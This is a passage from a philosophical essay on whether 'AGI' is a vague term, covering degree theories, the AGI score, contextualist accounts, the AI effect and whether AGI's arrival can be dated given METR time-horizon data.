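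Doubts add up in a similar way. An author may be confident of every sentence in her book and also confident that the book contains a mistake, which philosophers call the preface paradox. Keefe (2021) asks in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning* whether this similarity supports a degree theory of vagueness. The support seems weak, because the author's doubts concern mistakes that somebody could find, whereas system 56 stays borderline even when everyone has all the facts.

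It is less clear what verities are. We have now interpreted the figure of 16/31 for system 56 as a supervaluationist's count of cutoffs, an epistemicist's odds and a verity, and only the odds are a measure of ignorance. Decock and Douven (2017) point out that Edgington does not explain what verities derive from or why they should behave like probabilities. They try to provide an explanation by treating concepts spatially and deriving verities from how concepts relate to each other.

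Edgington also keeps bivalence, and suggests that her account and the classical one describe the same thing and don't compete. *Verities and truth-values* rejects this, arguing that classical semantics conflicts with plausible principles about how the two accounts relate. The two do seem to be in tension, because if every statement in the row is true or false, truth must begin at some particular verity, and it is hard to see why it should begin at 0.52 and not at 0.55.

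### Why 0.52 and not 0.53?

The straight line from system 40 to system 71 was an arbitrary choice. Degrees could just as well rise slowly at first and quickly later, or the reverse. If *x* is (*n* − 40)/31, the formula *x*² makes system 56 AGI to degree 0.27, and 1 − (1 − *x*)² makes it AGI to degree 0.77. All three curves assign the correct degrees to the clear cases, and none changes by more than 0.07 between neighbouring systems.

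Smith answers in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008) that a vague word has many acceptable assignments of degrees, and that no single one is right. On this view, which he calls fuzzy plurivaluationism, people can safely say whatever holds on all the acceptable assignments. They can say that "system 60 is AGI" is truer than "system 50 is AGI", because all three curves agree, but not that "system 56 is AGI" is true to exactly degree 0.52.

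This answers much of the objection that degrees are falsely precise, but "acceptable" is vague, just as "admissible" is. The half-true contradiction also remains, since "System 56 is AGI and it is not" is true to degree 0.27, 0.48 or 0.23, depending on the curve.

A sharp line also remains at each end of the borderline region. On all three curves, "system 40 is AGI" is wholly false and "system 41 is AGI" is slightly true. A curve that never reached 0 would remove the lower line, but then "a pocket calculator is AGI" would be slightly true.

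### How people judge borderline contradictions

Ripley tested whether ordinary speakers also reject contradictions about borderline cases. He showed 149 undergraduates in North Carolina a slide with seven pairs, each a circle and a square. The circle was as far from the square as the slide allowed in the first pair, closer in each pair after that, and touching the square in the last. Each student rated one of four contradictions, such as "The circle both is and isn't near the square," for all seven pairs on a scale from 1 ("Disagree") to 7 ("Agree").

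Average agreement was just above 2 at both ends and peaked at 4.1 for the third pair, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, where a fuzzy theorist would expect a half-true sentence to land. But students gave their highest ratings to different pairs, so averaging lowered the peak. The students' highest ratings averaged 5.3, and more than half gave a 6 or 7 to at least one pair. Ratings rose to a peak and then fell for 76 students, while only 14 answered 1 throughout, as someone who rejects every contradiction would.

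These high ratings are hard to explain on a theory that says no contradiction is more than half true. A fuzzy theorist could reply that a student may choose 7 for a sentence she takes to be only half true, but Ripley answers that the theorist would then have to explain what kind of scale would reveal the difference. He thinks the ratings are better explained by supposing that borderline contradictions really are true, or that the context shifts as people judge the two halves of the contradiction.

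Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, also asked about the halves separately. They showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada a picture of five men in a police line-up, with heights from 5′4″ to 6′6″. The students marked four statements about each man "True", "False" or "Can't tell". They were most divided about the man who was 5′11″:

| Statement about the 5′11″ man | True | False | Can't tell |
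|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

Of the 34 students who accepted "tall and not tall", 11 marked both "tall" and "not tall" false. Neither degree theory fits these answers, because Łukasiewicz's rules and Edgington's both prevent an "and" statement from being truer than either of its halves. The students had only three options for each answer, which was too few to measure degrees of truth but enough to show this pattern.

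Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that "tall" can mean tall on every reasonable way of drawing the line (the strong reading) or tall on at least one (the weak reading). Listeners normally assume the strong reading, so they deny both that a borderline man is tall and that he is not tall. Nobody could be "tall and not tall" on the strong reading, so they give that phrase the weak reading, which makes it true of exactly the borderline cases. If this is right, someone who says that a model "is and isn't AGI" probably means that it is a borderline case, and a judge has no reason to treat the remark as nonsense.

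### The AGI score

Percentages for AGI already circulate, and they can look like degrees of truth. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors, provides the best known, an "AGI Score" for AI systems that runs from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. The score covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
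|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new experiences | 0 | 0 |
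| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These figures are old for this field. In August 2026 the project's page, *A Definition of AGI*, still gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 as its examples, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the scores from the original table.

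The last digit of GPT-5's score means little, since *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports the score as 58%, not 57%. Hendrycks and his co-authors also don't set a fixed exam. They describe tasks and let people judge whether a system can do them, so they expect different graders to arrive at different scores.

### From a score to a degree of truth

GPT-5's score of 57% means that it earned 57 of the 100 available points, not that "GPT-5 is AGI" is 57% true. Similarly, a man who is 1.2 metres tall is two-thirds as tall as a man who is 1.8 metres, but "he is tall" is not two-thirds true of him. If scores were degrees of truth, "GPT-4 is AGI" would have been more than a quarter true in 2023. Wu Jiangfeng (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese commentary on the claims about GPT-6 Astra, warns against the similar mistake of turning Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 into "99.9% AGI".

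Turning scores into degrees of truth requires a function that assigns 0 to every score that clearly falls short of AGI, assigns 1 to every score that clearly suffices, and never decreases as the score rises. The table below compares three such functions. The first takes "100% signifies AGI" literally. The other two rise in a straight line between endpoints invented for the example.

| AGI score | 1 only at 100% | Rises from 60% to 95% | Rises from 40% to 90% |
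|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 57% | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the middle function, "it is AGI" is 57% true of a system that scores 80%. The literal function is not obviously the best one, because a system might match a well-educated adult, which is how Hendrycks and his co-authors informally define AGI, with a score below 100%. They describe a score of 100% as mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree guarantees.

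Surveys could replace the invented endpoints. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an S-shaped curve for "tall" that gives the probability that a person's height exceeds a variable threshold. Researchers could likewise ask informed people for the lowest score they would accept as AGI, then plot the share who would call a system AGI at each score. The researchers would need a further argument to show that this share is a degree of truth.

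Without a function that converts test scores into degrees of truth, a forecasting site that partially resolved "Is GPT-5 AGI?" at 0.57 would just be recording a test score. Similarly, a death toll is not itself a measure of how true it is that an outcome was catastrophic.

### Weights, and systems that cannot be ranked

The total also depends on the weights. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven shared the remaining 40% equally, it would score 74%. If the total were a geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) instead of an ordinary average, GPT-5 would score zero, because one of its ten scores is zero.

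Equal weights can also hide a serious weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage. Its speed adds nine points to its AGI score, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and his co-authors admit that other weights could be reasonable and that the total could mislead. They recommend publishing a system's whole profile alongside the total.

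Hendrycks and his co-authors took their list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an established account of human intelligence, which gives the list some independent support. Aguilera Briones points out that this support does not extend to the later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results for AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors also chose which abilities to include. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, one standard list in the theory has 16 broad abilities, and they left out six physical or sensory ones.

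Some systems would be hard to rank even with better weights. Suppose one system gets full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage, while another gets nine out of ten on everything. Both score 90%, so they are AGI to the same degree if that degree depends only on the total score. But few people would call them equally close to AGI. If they were exactly equal, a small improvement to one would make it the closer of the two, but in practice it might not settle which is closer.

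The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about colours. When two reddish patches differ in hue, brightness and saturation, there may be no answer to which is redder. But if degrees of truth are numbers between 0 and 1, there has to be one, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

A degree theorist can borrow from Smith and accept many weightings, ranking one system above another only if it scores higher on all of them. Neither of the two systems with 90% would then rank above the other, since extra weight on memory favours one and extra weight on anything else favours the other. GPT-5 would still rank above GPT-4, because it scored higher on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three. Its total is therefore higher on any weighting that gives some weight to at least one of those seven.

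## Contextualism: shifting standards and the AI effect

A company that wants software to keep its accounts might weight memory heavily in an AGI score, while a scientist who studies learning might give more weight to solving unfamiliar problems, and neither would be mistaken. Contextualists think vague words generally work this way. On their view, what "AGI" applies to depends on the conversation, including its purpose, the comparison the speakers have in mind and what they have already said. So "System 56 is AGI" can be true in one conversation and false in another on the same day.

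Hardly anyone denies that context matters to some extent, since a tall jockey may be a short man. Contextualists make the controversial claim that shifts in context explain the sorites argument.

### Standards that rise and fall

David Lewis described such shifts in "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" (1979). He compared a conversation to a baseball game with a running score, except that the score of a conversation tends to adjust to fit what people say, which he called accommodation. For example, "France is hexagonal" is acceptable in a chat about the rough shapes of countries but not among map-makers. If someone says it and nobody objects, the standard of precision drops far enough to make it acceptable.

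He thought that speakers treat a vague sentence as true if it is true on enough of the ways of drawing the line, and that the conversation affects what share is enough. If half of the 31 possible cutoffs for the row of systems is enough, people can call every system from 56 up AGI. If they require 90%, they can do so only from system 68 up. Each step of the sorites argument meets even the 90% standard, because it is false on at most one cutoff, but the conclusion that system 71 is not AGI is false on all of them.

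Lewis also noticed that standards go up more easily than they come down. Once someone has mentioned the ragged coast of Brittany, it is awkward to keep insisting that France is hexagonal. Sceptics have the same advantage in arguments about AGI. When Toby Walsh predicts that people will find things an eight-year-old can do and GPT-6 Astra cannot, his listeners start to think of such things and become less willing to call Astra AGI. On Lewis's view, Walsh may have raised the standard, but that does not show that someone who used a lower one said anything false.

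### A line that moves along the row

Other contextualists think the line also moves as a speaker works along the row. Hans Kamp (1981) treated the sentences that speakers have already accepted as the context. Once an engineer accepts "system 55 is not AGI", that sentence becomes part of the context in which she judges system 56, and the systems are so alike that "system 56 is not AGI" is true there too. Every step is therefore true in its own context. Kamp still rejected the general claim that no step makes a difference, because anyone who added it to what she already accepted would have to call system 100 both AGI and not AGI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this may seem unintuitive, since the general claim is false although each step is true.

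Diana Raffman's 1994 account concerns the moment when the speaker switches verdicts. Suppose the engineer says "not AGI" up to system 57 and "AGI" at system 58. Raffman hypothesizes that the engineer's inclinations change all at once, much as a drawing of a duck can suddenly look like a rabbit. The engineer is now inclined to call system 57 AGI too, and perhaps everything back to system 52, although she denied it a moment ago. Raffman calls this backward spread. The engineer therefore never draws a line between systems 57 and 58 in a single context, because both fall short before the switch and both count as AGI after it.

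Raffman thinks tolerance seems true because people confuse it with a weaker principle, that two neighbouring systems deserve the same verdict when someone considers them as a pair. The sorites argument relies on verdicts about systems considered one at a time, which the weaker principle does not cover.

Delia Graff Fara, who began publishing her account in 2000, explained the moving line by the effort it takes to tell things apart. Her example is someone choosing a cherry tree for his yard. Distinguishing two trees of nearly the same height would take more effort than it was worth, especially while he is considering both, so he treats them as the same for his purposes. A company comparing systems 57 and 58 for one job might do this too. According to Fara, there is always a sharp line somewhere, but never between the two things the speaker is comparing, so the speaker never finds it.

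Stewart Shapiro's *Vagueness in Context* (2006) focuses on the public record of a conversation. Shapiro held that competent speakers may judge a borderline case either way, but may not let different verdicts on two nearly identical cases stand together. If a group of engineers says that system 57 is not AGI and then calls the nearly identical system 58 AGI, they implicitly take back their verdict on system 57, along with some of their earlier verdicts.

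These accounts work best on the forced march, where someone asks for a verdict on each system in turn. It is less clear that they answer the written argument, whose hundred conditionals nobody has to say aloud. Critics made this objection to Raffman's account in particular. A contextualist can answer that the argument relies on neighbours seeming only slightly different, which is partly a fact about human psychology. But a reader can still keep one context in mind and ask which of the hundred conditionals is untrue. The title of a 2010 paper by Jonas Åkerman and Patrick Greenough, "Hold the Context Fixed—Vagueness Still Remains", sums up the problem. Contextualists need a further theory of what happens within a context, and they have chosen different ones. Fara was an epistemicist, Shapiro used a variant of supervaluationism, and Scott Soames used a logic with three truth values.

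### Can the standard change in mid-sentence?

Soames compared vague words to words like "now", which refer to different things on different occasions. In 2003 Jason Stanley objected that such words keep the same reference when a speaker omits them and the listener supplies them. For example, "Jack is tired now, and Jill is too" cannot mean that Jack is tired at noon and Jill at midnight.

The sorites argument can take the same form: "If system 55 isn't AGI, then system 56 isn't either, and if system 56 isn't, then system 57 isn't either", and so on. The speaker says "AGI" only once. If the word works like "now", it keeps one meaning throughout, so a shift in context cannot explain what is wrong with the argument.

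Raffman replied in 2005 that vague words do not work like "now". "That elephant is big, and so is that flea" sounds fine, even though a big flea is much smaller than any elephant. The standard for "big" changes with the subject in mid-sentence, although the speaker says the word only once. But elephants and fleas are plainly different kinds of thing, whereas systems 55 and 56 are almost the same, so a contextualist still has to explain what would change the standard between the two systems.

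### Several stopping places in one context

In *Unruly Words* (2014), Raffman still thought that all vague words are probably sensitive to context, but no longer that this is what makes them vague. Even if everyone agrees to talk only about ballerinas in 2024, someone who starts at age 60 and works down could competently stop calling dancers old at 33, 32 or 31 and a half. Raffman calls the ages covered by each choice a range of application. "A dancer of 32 is old" is true relative to the ranges that include 32 and false relative to the others.

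Likewise, even if the engineers agree to compare the 101 systems with office workers in 2026, there may still be 31 places where a competent speaker could switch from "not AGI" to "AGI". These match the supervaluationist's cutoffs, but Raffman doesn't combine them into a verdict such as "supertrue" or "neither". For her, "System 56 is AGI" is true relative to some ranges and false relative to others. The sorites argument fails on every range, because each range stops somewhere.

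On this theory a stopping place is arbitrary, and a speaker who stops elsewhere has made no mistake, whereas anyone who ignored a true boundary would be wrong. Raffman suggests that people accept tolerance partly because they confuse "any line between these neighbours would be arbitrary" with "there can be no line between them". For example, a teacher who has to set a pass mark can't justify 50 over 51, but she can still set it at 50.

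### Where the AI effect comes from

Standards can also shift over years. People who work on AI have complained for half a century that people stop seeing a task as requiring intelligence once a machine can do it, a tendency now called the AI effect.

The complaint has many versions. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who greeted each success, such as a program that played good checkers, with "but that's not thinking". The same year, Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later protested in his *CV* that he had actually said, in about 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Several well-known books credit another version, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", to John McCarthy, a founder of the field. O'Toole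 (2024), in *As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*, could trace that attribution only to October 2011, after McCarthy had died.

Tesler's correction matters because "AI" is also the name of a research field, and a problem can leave that field without anyone changing their mind about intelligence. For example, programs that do algebra and calculus began as AI research, and O'Toole describes how they became part of the study of algorithms. Tesler's own version is about intelligence itself, so it is more relevant to AGI.

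Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, offers a psychological explanation. People experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they find it hard to credit a machine with intelligence without self-awareness. Since they are sure that the machine is not self-aware, they deny that it is intelligent. He overstates when he claims that the denial always comes after the machine's success, because ARC Prize said when it launched the ARC-AGI-3 games that mastering them would not prove AGI. Standards can also seem to shift because different critics are speaking. If one critic names chess as the test and another dismisses chess after a machine wins, neither has changed their standard.

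### What the experiments found

In *The AI Effect* (2023), the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether news about AI changes what people think is essential to being human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the design. Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes, ten that they thought AI shared (such as using logic, remembering things and recognising faces) and ten that they thought were distinctive to people (such as having a sense of humour, being moral and having relationships). They asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. People rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

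In the main test, about 800 people read an article and then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Half read about advances in AI and half about trees. Those who read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Santoro and Monin ran four experiments with nearly 5,000 people in total. In one of them, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

Santoro and Monin also expected readers to rate the attributes that AI shares as less essential to being human, but readers did not. They rated logic as essential as before. The results match only half of McCorduck's complaint, because people gave more weight to what machines lacked but no less to what machines could do. The question was about being human, and someone may think love is essential to that but irrelevant to whether a system is AGI. The experiments also did not show anyone abandoning a standard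 they had previously committed to.

The data come from the months before ChatGPT became widely known. Monin told Simmons that the effect was probably growing, but Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now routinely use such tools still feel threatened by them.

### Three reasons to change a standard

Suppose someone said in 2015 that a machine able to pass for a person in conversation would be AGI, and now denies it. Her context may have changed, she may have learned that conversation is a poor sign of general ability, or she may be protecting the conclusion that machines are not intelligent. The table shows what might distinguish these explanations.

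| Explanation | What she would say about her earlier claim | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The context changed | It was right for the purpose she had then | She gives the old answer again when someone restores the old purpose |
| The test was a poor sign | She was wrong about what the test required | Systems pass it but fail at things that people who pass it can do |
| She is protecting a conclusion | She never really meant it | She adds conditions only after a system meets the old ones, and can name no result that would change her mind |

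The purpose for which people use the word "AGI" has changed. The essay *Summits and Goalposts* cites an argument by Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, that around 2006 people used it to contrast imagined general systems with existing ones that only filtered spam or detected card fraud. Today's models are clearly general by that contrast. But people now use the word to distinguish among such models, and Toner finds it much less helpful for that. The same person could therefore call a model AGI by the standard of 2006 and deny that it is AGI by that of 2026 without contradicting herself. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard reports a friend's similar remark that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman.

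Hofstadter came to see chess as a poor test of intelligence. In 1979 he predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. In the passage, which Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he says that programs able to do so would be "programs of general intelligence", and imagines one that is bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov, the world champion, though it lost the match. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, quotes Hofstadter's reaction: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

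This looks like a textbook case of the AI effect, but Hofstadter admitted that Deep Blue had refuted his prediction about what chess requires, instead of claiming that he had never meant it. He also had a reason that anyone could check, which was that Deep Blue could not talk about poetry. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* adds that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. A human grandmaster can do both, so before such programs existed it was easy to assume that chess skill and general ability went together.

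Hofstadter then set music and literature apart from chess because they have an emotional depth that chess lacks. He also said that he would find it terrible if a computer created music or literature at an artistic level, so he had at least named an achievement that would matter to him. A suspicious reader might still see the distinction as a retreat to areas where computers seemed less of a threat.

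Others in The Spokesman-Review kept their standards. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He admitted that he had been wrong and had underestimated the role of brute force, but he still called what Deep Blue did thinking. The philosopher John Searle compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. He required consciousness and had already written a book against the possibility of mechanical thought, so no chess result would have satisfied him, even though his comparison sounds like something from McCorduck's chorus.

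Changing a forecast is also different from changing a standard. The computer scientist Drew McDermott told his students in 1996 that computers would not challenge the best chess players for many years, and he admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that this was wrong. He had misjudged when machines would reach a standard, but that doesn't show whether he moved it.

*Summits and Goalposts* borrows a test from the philosopher Imre Lakatos for whether someone is changing a standard only to protect a conclusion. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. By contrast, defenders of an Earth-centred universe kept adding circles to the planets' paths, which fitted the old observations but predicted nothing new. By analogy, a critic of AI may fairly raise the standard if she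 says what intelligence is and turns that account into a test that could show she is wrong. She is moving the goalposts if she only adds reasons why the latest success does not count.

The essay's example of fair practice is the series of ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet based on his account of intelligence as efficient learning. Each new set has tested further abilities, such as exploration and setting goals in ARC-AGI-3. Models can do badly or well on these tests, since leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026 and Astra did far better in September. The example is a good defence of making harder tests, but a weaker defence of continuing to say "not yet", because someone could produce fair tests for ever without saying which one AGI would pass.

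Another check is to apply a new condition to people. Monin noticed that people dismissed each advance in AI as mere mimicry and pattern matching, although humans also learn by imitation. A condition that disqualifies machines for learning this way should disqualify people too.

Sometimes a condition passes this check. *Summits and Goalposts* recounts a class discussion in which a student who knew some friends only through the internet realised they had always expected to meet these friends if either travelled near the other. The student would have been hurt if a friend had come nearby and said nothing. The student noticed this expectation because AI companions cannot meet anyone, but it had already applied to human friends.

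Dates can also count against an accusation. Gary Marcus's ten tasks date from 2024 and the more modest definition from 2025, so Forrester's complaint that Marcus raised his standard reverses the order. A fairer question is why Marcus judged Astra by the older tasks after endorsing a definition that was easier to meet.

### Arguing about how to use a word

Sometimes the two sides share no standard, and the argument is partly about which one to adopt. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) call this metalinguistic negotiation. They argue that people who mean different things by a word can still disagree, because each can use the word to recommend a particular meaning. For example, sports fans have argued over whether Secretariat, a racehorse, was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. They may agree on everything he did and still disagree about whether "athlete"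 should cover horses, because the title is an honour.

Chalmers would count this as a verbal dispute, though possibly one worth having. Plunkett and Sundell add that the fans can have it without mentioning the word's meaning. Jensen Huang and his critics may be doing the same when he writes that "AGI has arrived" and they deny it. Huang could test this by explaining that he only meant a system that beats people at many tasks. A critic who then withdrew her objection would have misunderstood him, while one who agreed that such systems exist but still objected to calling them AGI would be arguing about how to use the word.

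Many speakers would object that they are talking about machines, not language. Some may be right, since a critic could also doubt that Huang's systems actually beat people. But people often recommend a use of a word without thinking of it that way, so the objection alone does not settle whether they are doing so.

John MacFarlane applies a related idea to borderline cases in "Vagueness as Indecision" (2016). He builds on Allan Gibbard's theory of moral language, on which someone who calls an act wrong expresses a plan as well as a belief. On MacFarlane's account, an engineer who calls system 56 AGI expresses a plan to draw the line at 56 or lower. If she knows all about system 56 and still hesitates, more tests would not help her, because she has not decided how to use the word "AGI".

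This also explains tolerance in practical terms. The engineer has no reason to draw the line just below system 56 rather than one place higher, so any exact plan would be arbitrary, and she can usually do without one. She can still accept that every complete plan would draw a line somewhere. The account suits people who answer "Is it AGI?" with "What do you want to count?" It is less convincing for those who see AGI's arrival as a question of fact, like whether a ship has docked.

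### Recording the purpose, comparison group and date

Because what counts as "AGI" can shift, anyone who says that a system is or is not AGI should record the purpose of the claim, the people they are comparing the system with, and the date. "As of September 2026, Astra could not take over every desk job in this firm from the people who now do them" is much easier to check than "Astra is not AGI," which leaves all three open. Someone who thinks Astra matches an average adult at most mental tasks could accept the longer claim and still call Astra AGI for another purpose.

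The comparison group can change the answer, as it does for programming. Readers can tell from the date which version of the system she means and how people were using the word. If she gives a different answer two years later, they can check whether the system has improved, whether her purpose or comparison group has changed, or whether only her answer has changed.

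## Dating AGI when progress is gradual

A speaker can easily put a date on a claim about a system. It is harder to put a date on the arrival of AGI itself. If it came in bits and pieces, as Greg Brockman says, it is not clear which day a historian should write down. The problem can be set out as an argument:

- No single small improvement turns a system that is not AGI into one that is.
- AI advances only by small improvements.
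- Therefore, AGI does not arrive on any date.

This is the sorites argument applied to changes over time. Some people conclude from it that AGI will never arrive, others that the word "AGI" is meaningless, and others that the date is useless. A person can accept any one of these conclusions without the others. All three depend on the claim about small improvements, and it makes sense to check that claim first because it is about real AI systems.

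### Do AI systems improve in small steps?

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out the task length at which a model's chance of success drops to half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports this length as the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though it usually finishes them several times faster than the person would.

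The table shows how the horizon grew over ten months. The 2025 figures for the first three models come from a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and those for the other two come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | METR added it | 50% time horizon | Increase on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min | 20% |
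| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 h | About 120% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | About 140% |

The table leaves out several models, and METR added tasks over time, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the steps differ a lot in size. Grok 4 and GPT-5 each added less than half an hour, while Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, more than doubled its horizon. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she thought her forecasts were far too conservative, but she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and if the true value is near the bottom of that range, there was hardly any jump.

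Later figures are less certain. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, while Cotra's figure for 2019 to 2025 is a little over six months.

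A curve that doubles every four months rises by only about 0.6% a day, but the public never gets the system halfway between two releases. The systems people can use improve in jumps, and the size of a jump affects whether they can still dispute when AGI arrived. Suppose the best available system in the row of 101 jumps from number 38 to number 73 in one release. AGI then arrives that day on all 31 possible cutoffs, so nobody needs to know which cutoff is right. A jump from system 50 to system 58 crosses only eight of them. Ten cutoffs lie below the jump and 13 above it, so people can still argue that AGI came earlier or has yet to come.

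The steps are smaller inside the company, because a model improves throughout its training. Its engineers might not be able to say which week it became AGI, even if the public could give an exact date.

How large an advance looks also depends on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that a large jump on METR's chart may reflect a modest improvement in ability.

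There is also no single series of steps from less to more capable systems. Grok 4 had a longer time horizon than o3 at a 50% success rate, but a shorter one at 80%. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two and a quarter hours, yet among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third and failed every time on another third. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

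Results from November 2026 fit that expectation. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff had models design evaluations for them and judged none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models were given real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about their own internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 and 41 times too long.

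So the premise that each improvement is small is roughly right for training and wrong for some releases. In principle a release could skip the whole borderline region, but it would have to do so in paid work, learning and everything else that people include in "AGI", and the jumps so far look much too uneven for that.

### Would AGI never arrive?

If AI progresses in tiny steps from system 0, which clearly isn't AGI, to system 100, which clearly is, then AGI has arrived by the end. Arguing that it never arrives because no single step creates it is like arguing that nobody ever grows up because no single day turns a child into an adult. All four theories of vagueness reject the conclusion that AGI never arrives.

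A weaker claim is still true. Nobody can pick out one day and show that AGI arrived then and not the day before. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared reaching AGI with driving into the Bay Area. The comparison suits the question of dates, because two people driving from Sacramento to San Francisco may disagree about whether Vacaville counts as the Bay Area but can still agree that they were outside it at breakfast and inside it by lunch.

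Faster progress shortens the unclear period, which makes a vague event easier to date. If the best system advances by one place in the row each month, it takes 30 months to get from system 41 to system 71. At ten places a month it takes three months, and "AGI arrived that spring" might be accurate enough for most purposes.

### Is the word meaningless?

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on April Fools' Day, parodies the idea that a word without an agreed measure has no meaning. It offers seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". According to this proof, any machine will surely be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others,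 so nobody can coherently predict a machine that is larger than a human.

The joke works because a container ship is larger than a person on every measure anyone would think of using. Having many measures doesn't stop a word from applying when they all agree. But Garfinkel and colleagues also mention lamp posts, which exceed people "in narrow dimensions". A lamp post is taller than a person but thinner, so whether it is larger depends on what the speaker cares about. The parody refutes the claim that AGI is impossible because it is ill-defined. It doesn't help us classify a system that exceeds people on some measures but not others, and today's models may be like that.

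In a Nature commentary quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks concede that general intelligence has no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. But they reply that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries", such as that humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. This is a good answer to the charge that the term is meaningless.

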